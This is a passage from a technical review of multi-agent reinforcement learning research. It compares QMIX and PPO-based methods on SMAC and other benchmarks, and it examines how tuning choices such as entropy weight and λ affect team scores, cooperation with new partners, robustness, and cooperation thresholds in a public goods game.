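| SMAC, 3s5z | 13.36 | 20.39 | 19.57 | 19.66 |
| SMAC, corridor | 17.97 | 17.14 | 15.25 | 16.45 |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 18.49 | 18.40 |
| MPE, predator-prey | 19.44 | 18.52 | 24.50 | 31.18 |
| Foraging, small grid, two agents with limited sight | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, large grid, three agents | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
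| Warehouse (RWARE), four robots | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Neither family of algorithms did better overall. QMIX was far ahead in predator-prey, and the PPO methods were far ahead in the warehouse, where robots receive a reward only for a complete delivery. MAPPO and QMIX were close on SMAC.

By design, PPO and the other methods without a replay buffer trained for ten times as many steps as the methods with one, for example 40 million against 4 million in SMAC. Papoudakis and colleagues considered this fair because methods without a buffer need more samples but are not generally slower when the simulator is fast. The ranking is therefore relevant to someone with a fast simulator, but it cannot refute the belief that PPO needs more samples.

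IPPO's return on 3s5z suggests that something was wrong with its configuration. Although this map was used for tuning, IPPO's return was only 13.36, compared with 19.66 for QMIX. Yu and colleagues used at most a quarter as many steps on the same map, and IPPO won 96.9% of its games while QMIX won 88.3%. Returns and win rates are different measures, but IPPO was far behind QMIX in the first comparison and ahead in the second. The two sets of experiments differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

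### The MAPPO paper

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on 23 SMAC maps with six seeds and up to 10 million steps for every method. They wrote their own version of QMIX and tuned it with a grid search as large as the one for PPO.

MAPPO had a higher median win rate than QMIX on 22 of 23 maps and tied it on the other. But both methods won over 90% of their games on 15 maps, and each evaluation used only 32 games, so one game changed the win rate by about three percentage points. The gap exceeded 15 points on only three maps: 6h_vs_8z (88.3% for MAPPO against 9.4% for QMIX), 27m_vs_30m (93.8% against 39.1%) and corridor (100% against 84.4%).

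The difference was larger and more consistent in Football, where MAPPO's success rate ranged from 66% to 95% across six scenarios and QMIX's never exceeded 16%. The two performed similarly in the small MPE tasks. In five-player Hanabi, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and VDN 21.28, but the VDN score came from an earlier paper, not a new search.

Critic inputs may explain part of the SMAC result. MAPPO's critic received the global state and the agent's own observation, while QMIX's mixing network received only the global state. Yu and colleagues partly controlled for this by also running a QMIX variant whose mixing network received all the agents' observations. Inputs are unlikely to explain the football result because every agent already observes the global state.

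MAPPO's results changed even more than its ranking against QMIX. On corridor, they rose from 0% in the early manuscript to 100%. The ablations described earlier suggest two possible reasons, since both too many epochs and a critic limited to SMAC's general state hurt MAPPO on hard maps. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about centralised critics in general.

### QMIX with new settings

Hu and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2021, a month before the MAPPO paper. They disputed the better SMAC results reported for a series of algorithms that relaxed QMIX's constraint. They found that the algorithms' implementations also differed in optimiser, network size, number of parallel games and other details, and that these differences greatly affected the scores.

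They first changed one detail of QMIX at a time:

| Change to QMIX | Map | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adam instead of RMSProp as the optimiser | corridor | +100 points |
| Exploration falls over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | 6h_vs_8z | +38 points |
| The same change | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | +23 points |
| Hidden layers of width 256 instead of 64 | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | +18 points |

Increasing a setting did not always help. Extending the decline in exploration to a million steps made training collapse. λ has a similar role in QMIX's targets to the one it has in PPO's advantages. A moderate λ sped up learning, but a value of 0.9 harmed it. A buffer of 20,000 episodes was less stable than one of 5,000, probably because old experience records the behaviour of teammates who have since changed. These tests separate the effects of individual settings much better than a comparison of two papers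 can, although widening the hidden layers changes the network.

Hu and colleagues tuned every algorithm with the same search procedure on two maps and used one resulting configuration per algorithm for every task. QMIX averaged 94.9% across nine hard maps and a predator-prey task, while the four other value-based methods averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%, so the reported advantage of relaxing QMIX's monotonicity constraint disappeared.

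The result is less convincing for LICA, a policy-based method that removes the constraint entirely and scored 29.2%. To make network sizes comparable, the retest cut LICA's critic from about 30 million parameters to 389,000. LICA's original experiments also used 64 million samples, compared with 10 million in the retest. Its low score may therefore be due to the smaller network or the shorter training.

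This study included no PPO method, and the MAPPO paper used a separate implementation of QMIX, so neither paper compared the best-tuned versions of the two families with each other. The next table shows their median win rates. The first three columns are from Hu and colleagues and the last three from Yu and colleagues.

| Map | QMIX before retuning | QMIX, one configuration | QMIX, tuned per map | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
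|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 84.4% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 84% | 93% | 9.4% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 75% | 93% | 82.8% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% | 39.1% | 93.8% | 69.5% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% | 90% | 75.8% | 89.1% | 87.5% |

With per-map tuning, QMIX equals or exceeds MAPPO on every map listed, but its lead is at most nine points, which is too small to settle the ranking. On 27m_vs_30m and MMM2, even the untuned QMIX in the first column beats the tuned one in the fourth, by 17 and 10 points, so something other than the searches must be responsible. One possible cause is the game version. Hu and colleagues used StarCraft II version 4.10 and warn that their results are not directly comparable with earlier ones from version 4.6, which Schroeder de Witt and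 colleagues used. The studies also summarised their runs differently, with Hu and colleagues reporting the best median win rate for per-map tuning.

That explanation alone can't account for the difference on 6h_vs_8z, where QMIX wins 9.4% of its games in one study and at least 84% in the other, after retuning. The most likely cause is exploration. Yu and colleagues list the length of QMIX's exploration schedule among the settings they held constant, and Hu and colleagues found that lengthening it raised the win rate on this map by 38 points. A search of equal size for both methods can still favour one if it leaves out the setting that most affects the other.

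### Do flaws in SMAC explain the reversals?

Another explanation is that SMAC is too easy or too predictable to rank good algorithms. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this in *SMACv2* by training agents that saw only the time step and their own identity. Such agents can't observe the battle, so they can only learn a fixed sequence of actions. When trained with MAPPO, they did as well as normal agents on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, and they won many games on some harder maps.

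Agents can do well on some SMAC maps by memorising a sequence of actions, because every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same places. This casts doubt on EPyMARL's tuning procedure, which chose each algorithm's SMAC settings on 3s5z, one of those maps. Settings that help agents memorise a sequence may not help them react to what they see.

Predictability does not explain the largest reversals, however. The timetable agents failed on only four maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m. On the first three, QMIX rose from almost nothing to at least 93%, and IPPO's results on those same maps made it well known. Saturation can explain why most of the other maps show a tie, and why a lead of two or three points there means little. For the three hard maps, the tests by Hu and colleagues provide another explanation of QMIX's rise.

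*MARPO* (2025) raises a different objection, that SMAC's opponents vary too little and agents overfit to them. The newer SMAC-Hard therefore mixes opponent scripts and switches strategies at random. An algorithm could in principle lead on SMAC by exploiting one computer opponent well.

The problem extends beyond StarCraft. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 43% of them. This figure may undercount the tasks that need memory, because a non-significant difference can also result from too few runs. When current observations are enough to do well on a task, a good score is weak evidence that an algorithm can handle hidden information.

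### Where the comparison stands now

SMACv2 removes the predictability by randomizing teams and starting positions for each battle, and agents that followed a fixed timetable failed on all its maps. Ellis and colleagues also compared the two retuned algorithm families, using Hu and colleagues' QMIX code and Sun and colleagues' MAPPO code. They ran each algorithm for 10 million steps with three seeds, using the best settings found.

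QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. It was far ahead in two scenarios with Protoss units, and elsewhere it reached similar final scores with less experience. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended, so a longer run might have changed the ranking. QMIX also needed more memory for its replay buffer.

Both the environment and the QMIX code had changed since the MAPPO paper, so the new ranking could come from better QMIX settings, less predictable battles, or both. Running the older QMIX configuration on SMACv2 too would separate the two effects.

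Later benchmarks have not produced a general winner. *Unreal-MAP* (2025), a platform built on a commercial game engine, finds that actor-critic methods, the family that includes MAPPO, do better with large teams, while value-based methods generally do better when team rewards are sparse. The sparse-reward finding contradicts the warehouse result in EPyMARL. *Unreal-MAP* used common settings for each family across its tasks, so the contradiction could come from the tasks, the settings or the kind of sparsity.

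Many new comparisons reuse old tuning. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) runs MAPPO and QMIX with EPyMARL's default settings and gives all algorithms the same number of steps. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses Hu and colleagues' QMIX code and configuration files, including Adam and λ = 0.6. Its exploration period is 100,000 steps, the value that proved too short on 6h_vs_8z.

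*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) uses different settings for PPO and for the value-based methods QMIX and VDN on SMAX, the StarCraft-like tasks in the JaxMARL simulation library. PPO runs 128 parallel games with a learning rate of 0.0005, while QMIX and VDN run 16 with a rate of 0.00005. All three train for 10 million steps, but PPO collects 16,384 steps at a time and the value-based methods collect 2,048. Identical settings would make little sense for methods that use data so differently, so a fair comparison depends on how well each type of method was tuned.

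*MARL-BattleGrounds* (October 2026), a team-combat benchmark, tuned both PPO and value-based methods. Its first round of 54 runs tested changes to QMIX, several PPO methods and PQN-VDN, a value-decomposition method that trains without a replay buffer. None of the changes to the PPO methods passed the benchmark's test for adoption. Multiplying the reward by ten passed for both value-based methods and gave them their largest gain. QMIX also improved with more training per game step and more frequent updates to its target network, the slowly changing network that supplies its learning targets.

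A comparison that skipped this search would have underestimated the value-based methods. The results are good evidence that tuning improves QMIX, but weak evidence about which family is better. The PPO methods were tried with only one or two changes of learning rate each, so better settings may exist for them. Most of them also learned from individual rewards, while QMIX learned from a team reward, and the long final runs continued a single run per method.

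Some tasks still leave room for improvement. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO, MAPPO and PQN-VDN in a survival world where agents have to mine, build and fight together. After searches over training settings and 3 billion steps, the strongest learner reached 18% of the maximum reward at the hardest level. That score is too low for a ceiling effect to hide differences between algorithms, but the agents receive individual rewards by default, so this is not a pure shared-reward task.

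Even a reliable ranking of algorithms by score would not show which ones produce the best-coordinated agents. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained value-based and actor-critic agents to divide tasks among themselves and counted how often several agents chose the same task. Policies with almost the same return differed substantially in how often these conflicts occurred, and penalising conflicts changed the agents' behaviour but barely affected the return.

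### Which conclusions depended on tuning?

Results on SMAC and SMACv2 count against the claim that cooperation needs a centralised value estimate. With the settings of Yu and colleagues, IPPO won at least 69.5% of its games on every SMAC map, and on SMACv2 it performed almost the same as MAPPO. The opposite claim, that a centralised critic is harmful, depended on an early MAPPO configuration and did not hold up either.

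A weaker claim, that central information helps in some tasks, has held up better. In Hanabi, MAPPO's average lead over IPPO grew with the number of players:

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 2.29 |

For the best runs with five players, the lead was only 0.62, so much of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. MAPPO also scored higher than IPPO in EPyMARL's warehouse results, 49.42 to 31.82. The size of the benefit still depends on the program. On MMM2, MAPPO's return was over 50% higher than IPPO's in EPyMARL, but their win rates in the MAPPO paper differed by only four points.

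PPO matched or beat a tuned QMIX on most SMAC maps with the same number of steps, so the belief that PPO needs too many samples was wrong as a general rule. But QMIX learned faster on SMACv2 when both families of algorithms had good settings, so PPO did need more samples there.

Once value-based methods were tuned equally, relaxing QMIX's constraint no longer improved play on SMAC. Hu and colleagues argue that the constraint does no harm there because SMAC rewards damage and kills, which can be credited to individual agents. This argument would not apply to games like their three-action example, where an action's value depends on the partner's choice. QMIX found the best joint action in that example only after they changed the game's penalty from −12 to −0.5.

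Both families struggled with risky coordination. Papoudakis and colleagues repeated the Penalty and Climbing games for 25 rounds. In Penalty, when the penalty for a mismatch was 25 or more, all nine algorithms ended with about 50 points, the total from playing the safe action, out of a possible 250. In Climbing, they averaged between 170 and 195 out of a possible 275. The tasks the paper names for tuning do not include these games, so other exploration settings might still help. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found the same failure with IPPO in a stag hunt with a penalty. They saw no sign of the problem in the SMAC maps they studied, so a high SMAC win rate does not show that an algorithm can overcome it.

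## Do settings chosen for team score also give cooperation with new partners?

Researchers usually tune multi-agent PPO by choosing the settings with the highest self-play return. In Hanabi, this can select agents that fail with new partners. Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO with a low and a high entropy weight for two, three, four and five players, and the low weight gave the higher self-play score each time. With four players, the difference was 0.25 points out of 25. But when playing with partners from other runs, agents trained with the low weight scored 0.31, while those trained with the high weight scored 24.10.

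### How separate runs settle on different conventions

The failures come from symmetries in the game, which are relabellings of situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the toy game from the first section, players earn 2 for matching on A or B, −2 for mixing the two, and 1 if either plays C. Swapping the names A and B leaves these rewards unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry. A pair in self-play still gains by settling on one of the two, which breaks the symmetry.

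The entropy weight affects whether this happens. Suppose that both players use the same policy and that each action's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/c_e), as in the two-action formula. The stable outcomes can then be calculated:

| Entropy weight | Plays A | Plays B | Plays C | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, if the run drifts towards A | 84% | 0.1% | 16% | A |
| 0.5, if the run drifts towards B | 0.1% | 84% | 16% | B |
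| 1.2, in every run | 28% | 28% | 44% | C |

The change comes at an entropy bonus weight of about 1.1. Below that weight, if agents choose A slightly more often than B, A earns a higher reward, so they choose it even more often. Above it, the entropy bonus pushes the probabilities of the two actions together faster than the difference in reward can push them apart.

At a weight of 1.2, players who sample their actions average 0.69. Under greedy evaluation, they always play C and score 1 with a partner from any run. An experimenter comparing self-play scores would still choose the lower weight, because greedy pairs trained with it score 2.

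### Why a high entropy weight makes runs agree

Forkel and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every finite shared-reward game. Their theorem assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history of observations. It also assumes exact gradient flow, in which training follows the true gradient in infinitely small steps. It shows that each game has a finite entropy weight above which training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point. This policy respects all the game's symmetries, and agents from different runs score as well together as agents from the same run.

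The proof can be sketched in four steps:

1. Without rewards, only the entropy bonus acts. Training then has a single resting point, the policy that chooses evenly among all actions, and it returns there after any small displacement.
2. A very high entropy weight is equivalent to very small rewards. Small rewards shift the resting point slightly, but there is still only one in that neighbourhood, and it still attracts nearby policies.
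3. Policies far from even choice cannot stay there. The pull of the bonus outweighs the limited push of the rewards and brings them into that neighbourhood.
4. Relabelling a resting point according to a symmetry gives another resting point. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

In an earlier version of the paper, Forkel and colleagues also claimed convergence for steps of finite size with noisy gradient estimates, a setting closer to real training. They later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still conjecture that it is true. The theorem therefore doesn't cover PPO as people run it, with neural networks, clipping and an imperfect critic. It explains why a high entropy weight could help, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

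The result also depends on using PPO's kind of entropy bonus. Forkel and colleagues add a second round to the toy game that happens only if the players scored 2 in the first. Each player then chooses among ten actions that all give zero reward. Unlike PPO's bonus, maximum-entropy learning also rewards actions for the randomness that follows them, so it gives the players an extra incentive to settle on A or B in the first round. A higher entropy weight strengthens that incentive.

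The theorem guarantees compatibility but not a good score, since agents that act almost at random are also compatible. Greedy evaluation, in which each agent always takes its most probable action, can recover much of the score lost to this randomness. At the resting point, that action also has the highest expected return against the partner's noisy play. Agents can therefore choose worse actions often in training, as long as they rank their actions correctly.

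### Results in Hanabi and Overcooked

For two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues tried ten entropy weights from 0.01 to 0.10. A weight of 0.05 gave the best cross-play score, and they trained new runs with it so that a lucky run in the search could not inflate the result. The table lists self-play scores, then cross-play scores, both under greedy evaluation. The high entropy weight is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

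| Players | IPPO, weight 0.01 | IPPO, high weight | IPPO, high weight, split network | Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.35 / 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.48 / 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 | – |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 | – |

The split network has a separate stream for information that all players can see. Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. A variant of this method had the best earlier two-player cross-play score, 24.30, so plain IPPO with a different entropy weight beat algorithms designed for cooperation with new partners. A two-player IPPO run also took less time, over 40 hours on one graphics processor compared with over 240 for a full run of Off-Belief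 Learning.

The lead of 0.15 points is small, and each score is based on four runs (five with five players). The difference in results between the two entropy weights is much larger, especially with three or more players.

The two-player cross-play score of 15.45 is less certain than it looks, because a second experiment with the same listed settings gave 22.78. In that experiment, a separate test of the advantage parameter λ, Forkel and colleagues again trained four IPPO runs with an entropy weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.9, as in the table above. The high entropy weight gave almost the same score both times, 24.45 and 24.48, so the low weight lowered the score by about 9 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other. With so few runs, the score depends heavily on how many happen to settle on similar conventions.

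The λ test shows that the entropy weight does not determine compatibility alone. Each cell again gives self-play and then cross-play scores for two players:

| λ | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.75 / 18.04 | 22.45 / 20.09 | 22.12 / 20.99 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.9 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
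| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

The highest self-play score in this table is 24.51, at λ = 0.8 and a weight of 0.05. Someone who tuned both settings for team score would choose that combination and get a cross-play score of 16.18. Increasing λ to 0.9 lowers the self-play score by 0.04 points and raises the cross-play score by more than 8.

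Forkel and colleagues attribute the harm from a low λ to the critic. When the advantage estimate relies heavily on the critic, a chance error in the critic that favours one of two equivalent conventions can push the policy towards that convention. A high λ avoids this but makes the estimates noisier. If the program normalises advantages, the noise also strengthens the entropy bonus relative to the rewards. That would explain why a λ of 1 is harmless with an entropy weight of 0.01 but ruins play with a weight of 0.05.

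Forkel and colleagues compared recurrent networks with feedforward networks, which see only the latest observation, and found that the feedforward agents needed much higher entropy weights to become compatible. This is probably because an agent without memory has to read its partner's whole message from a single observation, which requires very specialised conventions.

Agents trained with different entropy weights were almost perfectly compatible if both weights were high enough and close to each other. Two laboratories could therefore use somewhat different weights with little loss of coordination between their agents.

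Only one Hanabi player acts at a time, and the code leaves the waiting players out of the policy term and the entropy bonus. A program that averaged over all players would shrink both terms relative to the value loss, by half with two players and by four fifths with five. This difference could affect attempts to repeat these results.

In Overcooked, the useful entropy weights were even higher. Forkel and colleagues tested the five standard kitchens, with 48 runs per weight in four of them and 16 in the fifth. Under greedy evaluation, cross-play scores could keep improving as the weight rose to 0.50, and in some kitchens self-play scores did too. In those kitchens, tuning for team score could have led to a setting that also works with new partners, but only if the search included high enough weights. A weight of 0.50 is more than thirty times the highest that Yu and colleagues tried in Hanabi.

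### Games in which a high entropy weight fails

Some plans work only if the partner rarely makes mistakes, and a high entropy weight rules them out. Forkel and colleagues show this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can send the signal "on" or "off" without changing the score, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong guess loses them 10, and declining to guess earns them 1.

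The best pairs in self-play use the free signal and score 10. But a pair can use "on" to mean either cat or dog, and two players with opposite codes score −10 together. The best plan that doesn't rely on an arbitrary code is to use the reveal, which reduces the score to 7. Agents trained with entropy weights from 8.1 to 8.5 followed this plan when evaluated greedily.

If the reveal costs 8 points, the same plan is worth 2, still better than ending the game for 1. But no entropy weight led to it. The exponential rule from the toy game shows why:

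- Runs stop forming arbitrary codes only above a weight of about 8.
- At a weight of 8.3, Bob guesses correctly only about 70% of the time after seeing the pet, so a reveal brings in about 6.6 points before its cost. That justifies paying 3 but not 8.
- Paying 8 becomes better than ending the game only below a weight of about 4, where codes form again.

A high weight can also lead agents to ignore an option that would help them coordinate. In another game from Forkel and colleagues, players earn 3 for matching on the first or second action, 2 for matching on the third, and nothing otherwise. Two agents that always choose the third action would earn 2, even if they had never played together. But when partners act almost at random, each of the first two actions earns more on average than the third. Greedy agents therefore choose between those two without a shared rule and average 1.5.

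The lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* has the same structure. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1.0 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play agents scored 1.0 in training and failed with agents from other runs, while Other-Play agents all chose the 0.9 lever. A high entropy weight would probably not lead agents to that lever. With a nearly random partner, each of the nine levers has an expected score of about 0.10 and the tenth about 0.09, so greedy agents would choose one of the nine. Other-Play relabels those nine levers at random during training to prevent this, but it requires the game's symmetries to be specified in advance.

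In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only with entropy weights so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively. Chirra and colleagues list scores for the nine-card version with perfect memory, averaged over 12 runs per method:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| IPPO with a high entropy weight | 7.5 | 4.1 |
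| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The two IPPO versions have indistinguishable self-play scores, but one scores more than twice as much as the other with partners from other runs (cross-play). Other-Play scores lower than both in self-play but has the highest cross-play score.

The remaining gap is not inherent to the game. Chirra and colleagues had language models write Yokai policies as computer programs and revise them using self-play results. With GPT-6 Astra, the programs scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. This shows that both scores can be high, but it is not a like-for-like comparison with IPPO, because the researchers asked for policies that would work with independently made partners, and separate runs of one language model share everything it learned in training.

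### Three further tests of high entropy

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared their own method, MATE, with high-entropy IPPO in three other games. MATE builds on Other-Play and also shows each agent which parts of the scene its partner's network attends to. A high entropy weight did not both close the gap and keep self-play scores high in any of the games.

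In their Card Alignment Game, two players try to pick the same card out of five. Ordinary IPPO learned to do this in self-play, but agents from different runs matched only at the chance rate of one in five. Entropy weights up to 100,000 made no difference. This result is weak evidence about the entropy weight because no setting could have helped. The cards are interchangeable, and without MATE's extra input, the agents get no information about each other during the game. MATE reached a cross-play success rate of 82% because it supplied this information.

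Level-Based Foraging is a fairer test. Two agents move around a grid with eight apples and must load each apple together. Ordinary IPPO scored 0.36 in self-play and 0.23 in cross-play. A high entropy weight improved both scores and brought them close together, but the self-play score was higher at every weight.

The third test used a kitchen from OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked. In this kitchen, only one of the two agents sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from its partner's behaviour.

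| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 167.6 | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| High-entropy IPPO, weight with the best self-play | 208.6 | 120.6 ± 51.2 |
| High-entropy IPPO, weight with the best cross-play | – | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

Cross-play scores matched self-play scores only at entropy weights that substantially lowered self-play. Choosing the weight by self-play score lowered cross-play only slightly here, since the two high-entropy rows differ by only 5 points in cross-play. The 88-point gap between self-play and cross-play in the second row is the larger problem.

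These results don't settle which method is best. The 12 runs form only six separate pairs, and MATE's lead over the best high-entropy setting is about half a standard error. Benintendi and colleagues also chose the other PPO settings, including a λ of 0.8, based on self-play scores. In Hanabi, agents with that λ were still incompatible at an entropy weight of 0.05, so another λ might have narrowed the gap here too.

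The format of the observations had a larger effect than the entropy weight. An earlier study had reported a cross-play score of 47 for Other-Play in this kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8 and attribute the gain to centring each agent's view on the agent. The original format placed each view on a fixed map of the kitchen, and agents trained with it developed extra conventions tied to particular positions. An experimenter could easily leave the observation format out of the table of settings as a technical detail.

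### Do different implementations produce compatible agents?

Agents from different runs of one program share all its settings, but a stranger's agents would come from another program. Wolski and colleagues tested this in Yokai by pairing agents across variants of Other-Play with IPPO, as the first section described.

They began with three network types and entropy weights of 0.01 and 0.05. The higher weight improved self-play with every network, so in this game tuning for team score favored the setting that also helped cooperation with new partners. The 22 variants differed in λ, γ, gradient clipping and the numbers of hidden layers and minibatches, as well as in annealing and the other details named in the first section. Each of the 176 policies took up to nine hours to train.

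Among the 11 variants with an average self-play score of at least 5, the results were:

| Partner | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same variant | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| A run of a different variant | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that changing the variant lowers the score by at most about a third of a point. The scores are also consistent with the 4.8 for Other-Play in the Yokai table above.

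The conclusion covers only competent variants, because the other 11 were excluded. If two teams each picked one of the 22 variants at random, both would pick a competent one about a quarter of the time.

Excluding weak programs is reasonable because a team can measure self-play before its agents meet anyone else, so it could discard a weak program without knowing its future partners. Including weak programs would also have made it harder to distinguish incompetence from incompatibility. But if a certain λ or γ made agents weak, we cannot tell from the remaining data whether it would also have changed their conventions.

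The result also does not contradict the Hanabi experiments, in which λ and the entropy weight strongly affected compatibility. Unlike plain IPPO, Other-Play removes the conventions that come from the relabellings it is given. The variants were changes to one code base, and implementations written by separate teams from a description would probably differ in more ways. Wolski and colleagues note that their study covers one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method.

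Runs of the same variant also differed. In the variant without value clipping, three of the eight runs were clearly weaker than the rest. If every run plays every other run, those three affect 18 of the 28 pairings, so a few bad seeds could make runs of a sound implementation look incompatible with each other.

### Team score and behaviour under disturbance

A familiar partner can also behave in unfamiliar ways, for example when a sensor fails. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines how training settings affect teams in such conditions. In the paper, robustness is the team's return during a disturbance, and resilience is its return when it starts from the state the disturbance left it in and continues without further disturbance.

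The study used MAPPO, its relative HAPPO for agents that differ from each other, and MADDPG, which learns from a replay buffer. The 18 tasks covered robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. Starting from a default configuration, Li and colleagues changed one of 15 settings at a time, which gave 34 configurations. They tested the trained teams once without disturbance and under 13 disturbances, measuring both robustness and resilience for each disturbance. Their count of experiments is:

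```
5 seeds × 27 evaluations × 18 tasks × 34 configurations = 82,620
```

This counts evaluations and not training runs. Without the factor of 27, there are 3,060 combinations of seed, task and configuration.

The disturbances included noise in the observations, changes to the environment, and agents that took random or harmful actions. An agent whose actions are disturbed resembles a new partner in some ways, but in the main design only one agent is disturbed, and it departs from its usual policy about one time in five. Otherwise it follows the conventions its teammates know, whereas an agent from another training run may follow a different convention all the time. Li and colleagues did not pair agents from different runs, so their results are only indirect evidence about cooperation with new partners.

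Under mild disturbances, configurations with higher team scores also tended to be more robust and resilient, so tuning for team score worked fairly well. This relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not guarantee robustness to another. A team that coped with noisy actions could still fail with noisy observations, and a team that coped with small disturbances to all agents could fail when a single agent was badly affected.

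Three common practices did worse than their reputation:

- parameter sharing between agents;
- generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the λ-weighted sum of surprises that PPO usually uses;
- PopArt, a form of value normalisation.

It would be easy to read this as a trade-off in which the three practices raise the team score at the expense of robustness. In the study's own tasks, however, they lowered team score, robustness and resilience on average. They raised the team score only in some standard benchmarks, which Li and colleagues tested separately with MAPPO. Higher is better in every row:

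| Task | With all three | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| SMAC, 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| MPE, Spread | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |
| Simulated robot, Ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| Simulated robot, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Parameter sharing helped in StarCraft and hurt in the robot tasks, where each agent controls different joints. GAE and PopArt helped a great deal in the robot tasks but hardly mattered in StarCraft. Li and colleagues report only team scores for these benchmarks, so their results don't show whether sharing makes a StarCraft team less robust. They do show that a setting that helps on one benchmark can lower the team score on another.

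The entropy weight comes closer to a trade-off between team score and robustness. Raising it alone tended to improve all three measures for MAPPO and HAPPO. Li and colleagues then used a regression to examine which effects of individual changes persisted when they combined several changes. For a weight of 0.1, the effect persisted for robustness (a coefficient of 1.23) but reversed for team score (−1.10). This is weaker evidence than a direct experiment, because each task had its own combination of settings.

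When to stop training also matters. Robustness and resilience kept changing after the team score had levelled off. Li and colleagues therefore evaluated all three measures during training and saved the version of the team with the highest total. This raised the team score by 2.9%, resilience by 2.5% and robustness by 13.6% compared with keeping the final version. Some improvement was guaranteed, because they selected the version by the same measures they reported. But the uneven gains suggest that the team score alone would have been a poor guide to which version to keep.

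## How do settings move the point at which agents cooperate in a public goods game?

In the spatial public goods game, unlike the shared-reward tasks, agents have an incentive to defect, and the payoff rule determines its size. We can therefore calculate what agents should do at each enhancement factor r and entropy weight, and compare this with what they did.

### The threshold at r = 5

When one of the 40,000 agents on the 200 by 200 grid switches from defecting to cooperating, it pays 1 unit into the pot of each of its five groups and gets r/5 of a unit back from each:

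```
change in own payoff      = 5·(r/5 − 1) = r − 5
change in others' payoffs = 5·(4r/5)    = 4r
```

Neither line depends on the neighbours' choices. At r = 4.5, an agent that cooperates always loses 0.5 per round and gives the others 18. The dilemma ends at r = 5, where the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

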